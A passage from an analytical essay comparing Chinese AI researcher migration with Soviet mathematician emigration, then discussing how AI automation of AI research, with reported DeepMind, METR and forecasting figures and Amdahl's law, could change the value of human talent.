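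Companies also create frontier experience by having engineers work on large clusters, so a country that owns most of the clusters can train more engineers with that experience, wherever they were born. AI know-how may be easier to replace after a departure than Soviet mathematical talent, which took decades to develop and depended on particular teachers in Moscow and Leningrad, because a good engineer can learn a lot from two or three large training runs. AI know-how also goes out of date faster, because methods change with each generation of models.

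### Two working rivals

Many émigrés would have done little research if they had stayed in Russia, so their work abroad was largely a gain for the world. Chinese AI researchers can do frontier work at home, so admitting them to the United States mostly changes who employs them.

The arrival of Soviet mathematicians had zero or near-zero effect on total American output in mathematics. This finding is a weaker argument against admitting foreign researchers in AI than it was in 1992, because AI is a contest with a rival. In an ordinary labour market, a country has no scientific reason to admit a newcomer who displaces as much research as he produces, but in a contest, admitting him still improves its relative position if he would otherwise have strengthened the other side.

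The same reasoning can count against admission. Russia had little money to bring its émigrés back, whereas China can offer returning researchers a laboratory or help them found a company. A researcher who spends five years at an American company and then goes home may help China more than one who never left. Whether admission benefits the United States overall depends on how many return, what they have learned and how long it stays useful. Most Chinese researchers who came before 2020 have stayed, which favours admission for that generation. The Soviet data, however, include no group of émigrés who returned to a strong competitor.

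China can also respond in ways that Russia in the 1990s could not. If the United States makes entry easier, Beijing can raise pay or tighten its travel rules. Borjas and Doran studied a single shock to which the Russian government hardly reacted. A study of AI migration would have to account for two governments reacting to each other, so even good data would give less certain answers.

### What happens when AI does AI research

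All these comparisons assume that people will keep doing most of the important research. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 on how its staff use AI. According to Huxiu's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), AI had written 91.3% of the laboratory's code changes by September, but about 88% of changes still needed people to set the direction, correct the AI or rewrite parts of the code. The remaining 12% counted as autonomous, meaning that a person had given fewer than three rounds of instructions.

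The 88% is a rough measure of how much people matter. It counts someone who typed four short corrections the same as someone who redesigned the core of a program. It also leaves out work other than coding, such as deciding which experiments are worth running.

A month later the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, published a much more dramatic forecast. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* reports that every contributor now thinks AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development a great deal. The main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one company.

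METR had published an estimate for Anthropic a few days earlier. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises its main result, that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the speed-up. "RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI.

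DeepMind's figure is consistent with this, because a researcher who has to steer almost every change can still finish twice as much work in a week. In *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), The News International reports an interview in which DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent progress. He was talking about AI that helps scientists design, train and debug new models, not AI that replaces them.

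Other evidence also points to rapid but incomplete automation. Owen (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, concludes from early results on a new test that AI cannot yet do so. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes coding agents that speed up the company's research but still perform unevenly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, find fast progress in the relevant skills of public models. The forecast for 2027 will therefore come true only if the trend continues for another year or so.

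If it does continue, human talent could become much less valuable. A company can run thousands of copies of a model that does useful research, which is like admitting thousands of new researchers without needing visas. The copies also compete with human researchers for chips, which are already scarce. A country with enough compute and a capable model could then manage with few human experts, and refusing entry to foreign researchers or stopping its own from leaving would make little difference to its progress.

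The opposite argument begins with the work that AI cannot yet do. Huxiu cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how far a process can speed up when only part of it gets faster:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/x)

If AI does half the work on a project ten times as fast, the whole project goes only about 1.8 times as fast. Even infinitely fast AI could at most double the speed, because people would still take as long as before to do the other half. Training runs that take months set a similar limit.

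The people who do the remaining half then limit how fast the research can go. Someone with good judgment about which experiment to run next might direct a thousand AI agents, so a good choice would achieve far more than it does today and a mistake would waste far more compute. Companies might want fewer researchers but pay even more for the best. A rival that hired a few of them could also gain more than it would today, since it would already have AI to do the routine work.

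Both arguments may be right at different times. As AI takes over more tasks, the people who can do the rest become more valuable, until AI can do those tasks too. Junior researchers would probably be affected first, because much of their work is writing code and running experiments that others planned. That could later reduce the supply of experienced researchers, since fewer beginners would get the practice they need.

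The Soviet studies followed some careers for 17 years, long enough for students to graduate and mathematicians to move to new fields. If AI replaces the best researchers in 2027 or soon afterwards, most of these slow effects won't have time to appear in AI research. If people still direct most of the work in the 2030s, a student who starts a doctorate now will have a long enough career for these effects to matter.
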